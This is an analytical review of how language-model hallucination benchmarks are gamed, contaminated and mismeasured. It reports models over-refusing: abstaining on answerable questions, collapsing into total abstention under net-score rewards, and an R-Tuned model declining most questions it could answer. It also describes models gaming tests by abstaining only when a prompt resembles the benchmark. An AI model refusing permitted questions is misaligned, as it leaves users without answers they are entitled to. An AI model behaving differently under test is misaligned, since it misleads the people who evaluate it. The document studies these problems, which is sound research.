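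Models also make errors on questions they have less reason to decline. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, models picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. In many of those cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so the error didn't come from a lack of knowledge. In another example from the paper, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car needs to be there. A model that has learned to decline obscure questions probably wouldn't decline this one.

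#### Declining them outside the test

A model could also learn to abstain only when the prompt resembles the test. Developers have some reason to want this because the Artificial Analysis index includes both AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions whose score counts only correct answers. To do well on the whole index, a model should guess on HLE-Diamond and abstain when unsure on AA-Omniscience. The two tests are easy to tell apart because the AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction about wrong answers.

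Kalai and colleagues would count it as good behaviour for a model to guess or abstain as instructed. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a score from a test that states one is weak evidence about ordinary use.

An instruction can also change how often a model abstains without making abstention depend on how likely the model is to be right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. When the prompt stated a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than a percentage point.

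When Moon told the models never to abstain, they answered between 35% and 61% of questions correctly. With the added line, the average model must therefore also have declined at least a quarter of all questions despite being able to answer them.

Moon's models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and they come from only four related training recipes. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

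Large models can also abstain too often. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave models four-option questions and told them to pass a question to a better model if their confidence fell below a stated level. Moon notes that GPT-4o passed on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered all of them, although the option of handing questions to a better model may itself have encouraged passing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule of this kind supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

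### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people target it, can apply to hallucination rates. A low rate may be a good sign if the model's developer never looked at it. Once developers choose training data and methods to lower the rate, they will also find ways to lower it that do nothing for users, such as having the model refuse at random. Kalai and colleagues don't name the law, but they describe the conditions for it when they point out that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout a model's development, from choosing data to choosing algorithms.

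The law describes a general tendency, but people often quote it as if it were a finding about a particular model. It doesn't show that a particular developer trained towards a particular test, or that a score that rose under such pressure reflects no real improvement. If the easiest way to raise the net score is to make a model better at recognising its own errors, users benefit from the pressure. A well-known measure also doesn't always change the models it is meant to influence. GPT-5.5 still had a hallucination rate of about 86% on AA-Omniscience five months after the test launched and seven months after OpenAI's own researchers had argued for penalising wrong answers.

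## Tests with questions the models could not have seen

A tester can check whether a model's score depends on leaked questions by comparing its results on two sets of questions. One set has been public long enough to have entered the model's training data. The other is unpublished but has questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does clearly better on the public set, contamination is the most likely explanation.

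Epoch AI's reruns of developers' tests could not provide this evidence because they used the same questions. They measured s + t, where s is a model's score on new questions and t is whatever extra it gains from training towards that particular test. New questions of the same kind measure s alone, so subtracting the score on them from the score on the original questions gives t. The comparison does not detect test-task training, which raises the score on the new questions too.

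### ImageNet and GSM1k

The method is older than chatbots. For years, researchers compared image-recognition programs on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

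Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Years of tuning to the old test could have explained the drop, but then the newest and best programs should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (up to 13 in the paper's first draft), while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems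 also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of that text.

Both studies are useful for interpreting a gap between scores on public and unseen questions, though neither measured hallucination. Unequal difficulty alone can produce a gap of more than ten points, so testers should run several models on both sets, including some trained before the public set was released. If the older models show the same gap, contamination isn't the cause.

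### AA-Omniscience's public and private questions

Artificial Analysis rebuilt AA-Omniscience as version 1.1 in October 2026, again publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest private. It then compared 86 models' net scores on the two parts. The scores correlate at 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

This result can't show whether any of the 86 models had trained on the test, because the new public questions were not yet public when developers trained those models. The rebuild removed the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis had published with the first version, so the new public set must consist of formerly private questions, newly written ones or both. Even a model trained on every benchmark its developer could find would have shown no excess.

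The comparison does show that the two sets are about equally hard, which makes it a useful baseline. If a model released in 2027 scores 15 points higher on the public questions, a difference in difficulty won't explain the gap.

Comparing the scores of models released in 2026 on the original 600 public questions and the 5,400 private ones would test for contamination. Artificial Analysis published the 600 in November 2025, so developers could have trained many of these models on them, deliberately or not. Jackson and colleagues compared the public questions with the full set at launch and found close results, but they had chosen the 600 so that models' results would match, and no model could have trained on them by then. Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have published the comparison for models released in 2026.

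Simple arithmetic still limits how much of the published progress these leaks could explain. The 600 questions made up a tenth of the original test, so

net score = 0.1 × public net score + 0.9 × private net score.

GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on the original questions, 44. If it had memorised the entire public set and scored 100 on it, its net score on the private questions would have been (44 − 10) / 0.9, or about 38. The best score at launch was 4.8, so even then, leaks from the published file would explain only about 6 of the 39 points of improvement since launch.

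Rankings are more vulnerable, because a model with a 20-point excess on the public questions would gain two points overall, which could be enough to pass a close competitor. Artificial Analysis ended any such advantage by removing the 600 questions in version 1.1, but it changed many other questions at the same time, so a model's change in score between versions can't be used to tell whether it had one.

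### How small an excess the comparison can detect

A set of 600 questions is too small to reveal modest contamination in a single model. Each question adds 1, 0 or −1 to the net score before scaling, so the standard error on n questions is

√[(share correct + share wrong − (share correct − share wrong)²) / n].

At launch, Grok 4 answered 39% of the original questions correctly and about 39% wrongly. For a model like that, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.78 / 600) = 0.036, or 3.6 points on the scale from −100 to 100. For the 5,400 private questions, it gives 1.2 points. The difference between the two scores therefore has a 95% margin of error of about ±7.5 points.

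Each leaked answer that turns a wrong response into a correct one adds a third of a point to the score on the 600 questions. A model could therefore have memorised the answers to 20 questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and the resulting excess of 6.7 points would still be within the margin.

Jackson and colleagues matched the two sets, which should make chance differences smaller than the formula implies. Testers could narrow the margin further by comparing a model's gap with the gaps of similar models on the same questions. But version 1.1 is a smaller test. If its public set is again a tenth of the total, it has 300 questions, and the same calculation gives a margin of more than 10 points.

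An average over 86 models can hide contamination in one of them. If one model had a 15-point excess and the others had none, the average would rise by only 0.17 points, and the correlation would hardly change. Someone looking for contamination should examine each model's gap separately, especially for models trained after the questions came out.

### Google's FACTS tests

Google's FACTS tests have larger public sets. Cheng and colleagues split the parametric test into 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions, and the search test into 890 public and 994 private. They withheld the private questions to reduce overfitting, and Kaggle, which Google owns, runs all the evaluations. But their paper reports only combined scores for the two sets, so readers can't tell whether any model does better on the public questions.

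Leaks could distort these scores more than they could distort AA-Omniscience scores. Each FACTS accuracy score is the average of the public and private results, so a 10-point excess on the public half would raise the score by 5 points. On the original AA-Omniscience, the same excess would raise it by one point. Separate public and private results would be enough to detect a 10-point excess, because the 95% margin on the difference between the two halves of the parametric test is about 4 points for a model with an accuracy near 50%. Google must already have the separate results, since it averages them.

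For the parametric test, separate scores at launch would have given only a baseline, as with version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. The grounding test is different because its second version reuses the prompts of the first, which Google released about a year earlier, before GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro came out. But a leaked grounding prompt helps a model less than a leaked factual question, because there is no reference answer to memorise. The judges compare each response with the document in the prompt.

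### Questions written after a model's release

Testers can also avoid leaks by writing their questions after a model is finished. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did this with a test of longer conversations, released in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is prompted to cite a source for its factual claims.

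For law, research and medicine, the grading system extracts claims, retrieves the cited sources in full where it can, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it describes questions whose answers should not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

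The hallucination rate in these three fields is the share of checked claims that fail, which differs from AA-Omniscience's measure. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function call. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims by hand. When judging whether the source supported the claim, the two agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and the automatic judge agreed with their consensus 88% of the time.

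Most of the opening questions were new to the models tested. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, wrote the research and medical questions, so they can't be older than that model. They were still unpublished when GPT-5.2 came out in December. The main exception is about 200 of the 250 legal questions, which come from an earlier study of legal research tools, but the follow-up questions to these are still new in every conversation.

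The new questions test older facts. Fan and colleagues used research papers published up to 2023 and medical guidelines from before 2023, so that the models would have had a chance to learn the material. Because the test doesn't depend on recent events, it suits comparisons between releases with different training dates.

The average hallucination rate without web search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking is a newer release and also reasons before it answers, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Fan and colleagues tested both releases with and without reasoning.

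| Hallucination rate, no search | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.8% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 33.5% |
| Research | 91.1% | 87.3% | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| Medicine | 92.8% | 83.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Programming | 50.3% | 41.2% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
| Average | 71.8% | 64.8% | 58.8% | 53.8% |

Thinking lowered the average by 7 points for GPT-5 and by 5 points for GPT-5.2. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 lowered it by 13 points without thinking and by 11 points with thinking. The newer release therefore accounts for 11 to 13 points of the 18-point drop, and thinking accounts for the other 5 to 7.

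The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* presents the whole drop as an example of larger models hallucinating less. Larger models did hallucinate less on this test. GPT-5-nano had a hallucination rate of 85.1% and GPT-5-mini 75.9%, and among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models the rate fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. But these figures compare models of the same generation, so they don't show whether newer releases hallucinate less.

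The gain from the newer release is too large to be due to chance. Fan and colleagues checked up to 15 claims per conversation, and these claims aren't independent, because an early mistake can lead to later ones. But even if all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together, the 95% margin of error on the 11-point difference between the two thinking models would be just under 6 points. Leaked legal questions can't explain the gain either, because the rate also fell in each of the other three fields.

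Differences within one field are less certain. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The rise of nearly five points from low to medium suggests that some of the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 improved on questions it had not trained on, and these questions are closer to ordinary use than one-line quiz questions are. But the improvement is specific to a task that requires citations. A true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination, so a model could lower its rate by getting better at matching claims to sources without becoming more truthful when nobody asks for citations. The judge is GPT-5-mini, which could favour OpenAI's writing style, although this should matter less when comparing two OpenAI models.

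HalluHard also lacks a matched set of older, public questions, so it can show that some improvement carries over to new questions, but not how much of the improvement on a published benchmark is limited to that benchmark's questions. HalluHard's questions have been public since February 2026, so they are no longer a fully unseen test for later models.

Web search made more difference than the newer release. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with missing or misattributed sources from 28.1% to 6.4%. However, sources still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. Someone comparing an older model without search to a newer one with it could easily mistake the effect of search for progress in the model itself.

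### A biography marked by its subject

A much smaller test avoids some grading problems. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked roughly 30 models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers himself. He is a software researcher who is not widely known, so developers have little reason to train for the question. He also knows his own biography better than any outside grader could.

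Newer models did not consistently make fewer errors. Errors fell from two in Claude Opus 4 to none in Claude Opus 4.5, but rose from four in Grok 3 to nine in Grok 4 and from one in Gemini 2.5 Pro to four in Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. Gemini 3 Pro invented a research group, gave the wrong year and topic for his doctorate, and placed him at McGill University for postdoctoral work that he did at TU Darmstadt.

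These counts are too small to establish a trend. If errors occur independently, a rise from one to four could easily be due to chance. Response lengths also varied eightfold, and a model that writes less has fewer opportunities to be wrong. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest response and made no errors.

The idea would be more useful on a larger scale. Monperrus suggests extending it to more researchers. If a few hundred people checked claims about their own lives or workplaces, they would produce questions that developers could hardly anticipate. They would need to count correct claims as well as errors, so that short or evasive answers didn't automatically look best.

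### Private questions on developers' servers

Testers are relying more on private questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them more weight in its overall index to prevent gaming. But private questions don't stay entirely private, because testers have to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs there. Jackson and colleagues have published the instructions that accompany each AA-Omniscience question, so a developer could search its logs for that wording to find the questions.

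The reference answers also pass through some developers' systems. Jackson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the original questions from source texts and to filter and revise them. During grading, each question and its correct answer go to a judge model, which came first from Google and later from OpenAI.

Nothing suggests that Google or OpenAI has trained on this material, and developers' terms for business customers generally rule it out. However, outsiders can't verify this, even by comparing public with private scores. A leak through the servers would raise the scores on both sets, so the difference between them could stay at zero. FACTS has a related problem because Google's own researchers built its private set. Other developers can't see that set, but Google has to keep it away from the teams that train Gemini.

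Newly written questions would help here too. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience contains some, alongside older private questions that Artificial Analysis had been sending to developers' servers for up to 11 months. If one developer's models did much better on the older questions than on the new ones, and comparable models didn't, that would be a reason for suspicion. The comparison between models is essential because the older questions left after the easy ones were removed may be harder than the new ones. Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have reported the two groups separately.

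Keeping the questions from the developer is simpler when a model's weights are public, because testers can run the model on their own computers. But most of the leading models on AA-Omniscience don't have public weights.

### New questions in a familiar form

Models can practise a test's format even if no developer has received its questions. Developers could easily arrange such practice for AA-Omniscience, because Jackson and colleagues released the original 600 questions partly to help developers build more factual models, and their paper explains how they generated the full set. Training on similar questions would raise a model's net score on both the public and private sets. Even newly written questions in the same format can't show whether the model would also improve for users.

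HalluHard provides a hint that the form of a question matters. Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, many about obscure or invented artworks and research papers. Models abstained substantially more often on these short questions than in the long conversations. They were also more likely to decline questions about invented works than questions about real but obscure ones, which they often answered wrongly.

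Training on short factual questions, the usual format of hallucination tests, could have produced this difference between short and long answers. The difference could also arise even without such training, because a model can simply decline a one-line question, while in a long answer it has to identify which detail among dozens to leave out. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to control the training themselves and then measure what changes in formats the model was not trained on.

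## Controlled experiments: training towards a test and rewording its questions

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what a model trains on or how to word its questions, so they know why its score changed, which they couldn't learn from published scores alone. But outsiders can only retrain models with public weights, and most of the retraining experiments below use models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. These retraining experiments show how a kind of training can affect a score, but not whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained that way or whether a far larger model would respond as strongly.

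### Training on reworded test questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to paraphrase the questions of three public tests. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained Meta's Llama 2 models, or the CodeLlama versions for the programming questions, on the paraphrases and tested them on the original questions.

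| | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 13B model, before | 13B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 45.3% | 88.5% | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.6% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 32.9% | 67.7% | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translation worked too. After training on MMLU questions and options in Chinese, the smaller model scored 74.3% on the English originals.

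Developers commonly filter their training data by searching for long runs of text that match a benchmark, such as 13 words for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. A paraphrase breaks up those runs. The filter was bound to fail in this experiment because Yang and colleagues kept rewriting any paraphrase it caught until one got through. But they also found rewordings that nobody had designed to escape a filter. CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model, overlapped with 12.8% of HumanEval.

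The Llama models trained on the whole paraphrased test 16 times, which is an extreme amount of exposure. The experiment also used every question in training, so it can't show whether the models improved at anything else.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They worked mainly with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

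They then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on the half used for training, and by just as much on the other half. Training on texts that only resembled the puzzles made almost no difference. The score stayed flat on a separate set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on them before the training.

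Comparing scores on public and private questions would not have revealed this gain. In one run, if the practised half had been the public set, a tester would have seen 87.5% on the public questions and 87.9% on the private ones.

Adding duplicates at a more realistic rate had a smaller effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, so they mixed rewritten MuSR puzzles into ordinary training data at that rate for each puzzle. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data, again on puzzles they hadn't been trained on. Part of Olmo 3's lead came from a decline in the clean version's score. Because the training data included duplicates of 125 puzzles at once, the duplicates made up 5% of the mix, which is a lot for one benchmark.

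The pattern also varied between tests. Training on rewritten logic-grid puzzles barely helped, but training on rewritten MBPP problems raised accuracy by 7 points on unpractised MBPP problems and by 12 points on HumanEval. Training on near-copies of MBPP therefore seems to have taught some programming.

None of these tests measures hallucination, and their results may not apply to factual questions. Practising one puzzle can teach a model a method for solving others, but learning who played harmonica on a theme song doesn't help it answer a question about the heating value of coal coke. Leaked factual questions could still teach the model the expected form of an answer and the habit of abstaining, which it could apply to unleaked questions.

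### Giving every model the same practice

Test-task training is harder to detect than contamination because there are no copied questions to find. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) give every model the same large amount of training on the task before comparing scores, rather than trying to detect earlier training. Models with no earlier training on the task should then catch up, because those that have already had plenty should gain little from more.

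They took 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. They divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

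C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power.

Before the extra training, θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

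Two further experiments strengthen this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave practice to only some of the older models, and those models gained an advantage much like that of the newer models. Giving both groups more practice removed it. In the second, the researchers changed the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers checked which answer a model gave the highest probability as a continuation. A large advantage appeared when they listed the same answers as options A to D. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when they removed the list of options. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

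After the adjustment, the best scores for a given amount of computing power improved only a sixth as much. The comparison holds computing power constant, so it doesn't show that practice accounted for five-sixths of all progress. A newer model that knows more because its developer used ten times as much computing power to train it keeps that advantage after the adjustment.

Nobody appears to have applied this method to a hallucination benchmark, though it should be possible for models with public weights. A researcher could train Kimi K2 and K2.5 on the same short factual questions, with the same penalty for errors, and run AA-Omniscience again. If most of the 20-point difference in net score disappeared, K2.5's advantage would have come largely from practice at questions of that kind. For models without public weights, outsiders would need the developer's help.

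### How far learned abstention spreads

Several teams have used one set of questions to train models to abstain, then tested the models on other questions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful figures in *KARL*. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 19,200 items from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. They tested the models on unused questions from the same collection and on five other tests.

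They compared several training methods, and two matter most here. One, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *TruthRL*, rewards the model with the same points as the net score, so the experiment shows what can happen when a developer trains directly for that score. Gao and colleagues' own method, KARL, has the model try each question several times. It penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer if any attempt is correct, and gives a point for abstaining if none is.

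The table gives the results for Llama, as correct and wrong answers out of all questions. The remainder are abstentions.

| | Before: correct / wrong | Net-score reward: correct / wrong | KARL: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (trained) | 38.7% / 55.3% | 34.9% / 11.5% | 42.7% / 16.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.6% / 27.1% | 61.4% / 6.3% | 67.9% / 8.6% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8% / 43.9% | 39.0% / 4.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% |
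| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 81.7% / 18.0% | 71.9% / 10.0% | 80.0% / 10.9% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 64.3% / 33.6% | 53.4% / 18.5% | 62.5% / 26.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% / 15.8% | 85.5% / 11.5% | 86.1% / 12.6% |

With the net-score reward, Llama's net score rose by 40 points on Natural Questions, the collection used for training. It rose by an average of about 8 points on the other five tests, with changes ranging from −2 to 23. KARL's gains were larger, at 43 points on Natural Questions and an average of about 14 on the other tests.

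Those averages understate how well the training carried over to the other tests, because Llama made fewer errors on most of them to begin with. KARL removed 70% of Llama's earlier errors on Natural Questions, 68% on TriviaQA and 78% on BioASQ. On the three tests that aren't short factual questions, it removed 39%, 22% and 20%. Qwen's results were similar, as KARL removed 38% to 48% of its errors on the three factual sets and 5% to 12% on the others.

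The kind of task therefore mattered far more than the subject, which made little difference. Biomedical questions have little in common with everyday Google searches except that both ask for a short fact. The weaker effect on the other tests could have a harmless explanation, since many errors in mathematics and logic are slips in reasoning, which a model may find harder to notice than a gap in its knowledge. Whatever the cause, a large improvement on a short-answer test like AA-Omniscience could mean a real improvement on other short factual questions but little on the rest of what people ask. Long answers differ even more from the questions on such a test. Gao and colleagues didn't test long answers, and they acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is poorly suited to them.

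Other evidence on transfer is consistent with this. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with an adjustable penalty for wrong answers. They report that the effect on medical questions carried over to a medical dataset they hadn't used in training.

#### Needless refusals

Abstention training can do much more harm outside the trained benchmark than on it. Gao and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, an older method that relabels uncertain training questions with "I don't know" and trains the model to copy the labels. On Natural Questions, R-Tuning cut Llama's wrong answers to 18.4%, close to KARL's 16.7%. By AA-Omniscience's definition, R-Tuning's hallucination rate was lower than KARL's, at 24% against 29%.

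On ARC-Challenge, however, the R-Tuned model abstained on 87.8% of questions. Llama had answered 81.7% of them correctly before the training, so at least 69% of all the questions were ones it had answered correctly before and now declined. Someone who saw only the Natural Questions hallucination rates would have chosen the wrong model.

The net-score reward was less damaging, but correct answers still fell by 17 points on BioASQ and 11 on BBH. Wei, Yang and colleagues report a much smaller loss in their own tests. Across four sets of factual questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. When they supplied retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. The two teams started from the same model and used the same reward, so the size of the loss evidently depends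 on other details of the training.

One reason is that this kind of training can lead a model to abstain on every question. The model answers each question several times, and the training reinforces responses that score above the group's average. When wrong answers outnumber correct ones, the average under the net-score reward is negative, so an abstention, which scores zero, is above average. This happens in many groups early in training on hard questions. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, the model reached 100% abstention and stopped learning, because no response scores above average when all are identical.

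*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models that search for information before answering. In reinforcement learning from scratch, a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led models to refuse 99.9% of questions. Developers would notice a failure like that, so a released product is more likely to have a smaller problem, such as refusing 10% too often in fields that its developer doesn't test.

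#### What equal practice reveals about two models

Gao and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen the same training, so their results also serve as a small test of the equal-practice method on factual questions. Before training, the two models had similar net scores on Natural Questions, −17 for Llama and −22 for Qwen. After training with KARL, Llama scored 26 and Qwen 2. Llama could already answer more questions correctly before training, but its extra wrong answers hid most of this advantage, because it abstained on only 6% of questions while Qwen abstained on 33%. Equal practice can therefore widen a difference between models as well as narrow it. These are rival models of a similar age, so the result is not evidence about progress between releases.

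When Gao and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, and not abstentions, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. Its accuracy rose by 18 points on Natural Questions and by 10 on BioASQ. Training on Google questions can't have taught Llama many of the biomedical answers, so it probably made Llama better at recalling facts it already had, or at giving them in the form the grader expected. Higher accuracy on a factual test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned new facts.

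### Rewording the questions

Researchers can also change the test instead of the model. If a model has memorised a benchmark's wording, its accuracy should fall on reworded questions that require the same knowledge. This method works on any model that outsiders can query, including those without public weights.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B on reworded MMLU questions in March 2026. They took about 100 questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a plain paraphrase, and the other used indirect reference, describing the people or things in the question by an associated property or event instead of naming them.

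Averaged over the models, accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The indirect versions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in law, from 63.5% to 43.7%, and by 19.9 points in ethics, from 61.5% to 41.6%. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that much of the models' performance in these fields reflects familiarity with the wording.

The numbers are too small to support that. The published percentages are consistent with six models each answering 16 questions per subject, so each fall represents 19 fewer correct answers out of 96. If GPT-4o's rewriting had made three of the 16 questions ambiguous or unanswerable, and all six models had previously answered them correctly, that would account for 18 of the 19.

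Other results in the study are hard to explain. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or read its answers. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on the paraphrases, which it had written itself, than on the originals. The average accuracy on the original questions is 61.5% in the results by model but 66.0% in the results by subject, so the overall fall on indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

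The evidence linking these falls to contamination is also weak. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for MMLU questions and argue that the subjects whose scores fell most are the most exposed. But for ethics, where the reworded questions came from MMLU's Moral Scenarios, they cite the contamination rates for Philosophy and Moral Disputes. For law, they cite the rate for Professional Accounting. Each of these rates is based on nine questions.

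The indirect versions are probably harder, which would be a basic problem even with better data. When a question describes a court case instead of naming it, the model has to identify the case before it can answer. In Moral Scenarios, where models judge whether the people in short scenarios did something clearly wrong, vaguer descriptions could hide the detail that decides the answer.

Models do fail at this sort of extra step when memorised wording can't be the reason. Hu and colleagues, who found that models confused similar scientists despite knowing the relevant facts, also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which an obvious cue points to the wrong option. These questions had no older version for the models to have memorised. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

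Changing a question's format can matter even without adding an extra step. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model learned to produce the same facts in different kinds of task during training. When a fact had already appeared in one task, the model could also produce it by the expected point in only 49.7% of cases for open questions, compared with 72.3% for multiple choice. A model can therefore know a fact in one format and miss it in another without having memorised any test.

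The plain paraphrases are a fairer test of memorised wording because they shouldn't add a step. Accuracy on them fell by 5.1 points on average, and two of the six models improved. A researcher could separate memorisation from difficulty by rewording some recent, unpublished questions in the same way. If accuracy on those also fell by 5 points, the rewording itself would be the cause, and only a larger fall on the old public questions would point to memorisation. The study didn't make this comparison. It also scored multiple-choice answers with no credit for abstaining, so even a clear result would have been about accuracy on MMLU and wouldn't have directly shown how often models present false statements as fact.

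## How well single tests measure what they claim to

A benchmark score can mislead even if no developer has trained towards the test. The questions may cover only a narrow part of the subject, some reference answers may be wrong, and the grader may make mistakes. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats a language model's abilities as quantities that testers have to infer from scores because they can't measure them directly.

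*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered qualities whose meaning researchers dispute. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

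These counts are approximate. Two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, including most of the hallucination tests that developers quote. A benchmark can also be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, so the best way to judge one is to look at its questions.

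### SimpleQA's questions

Many of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions are alike. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, along with clusters on Indian vehicle-registration codes and *South Park* episodes. They suspect the question writers had poorly designed incentives. The answer to 32.8% of all the questions is a date.

The Colombian questions make up 2.7% of the test, so a model that learned one good list of municipalities could gain almost three points of accuracy. That is more than the two-point difference between o3 and o1 in OpenAI's results.

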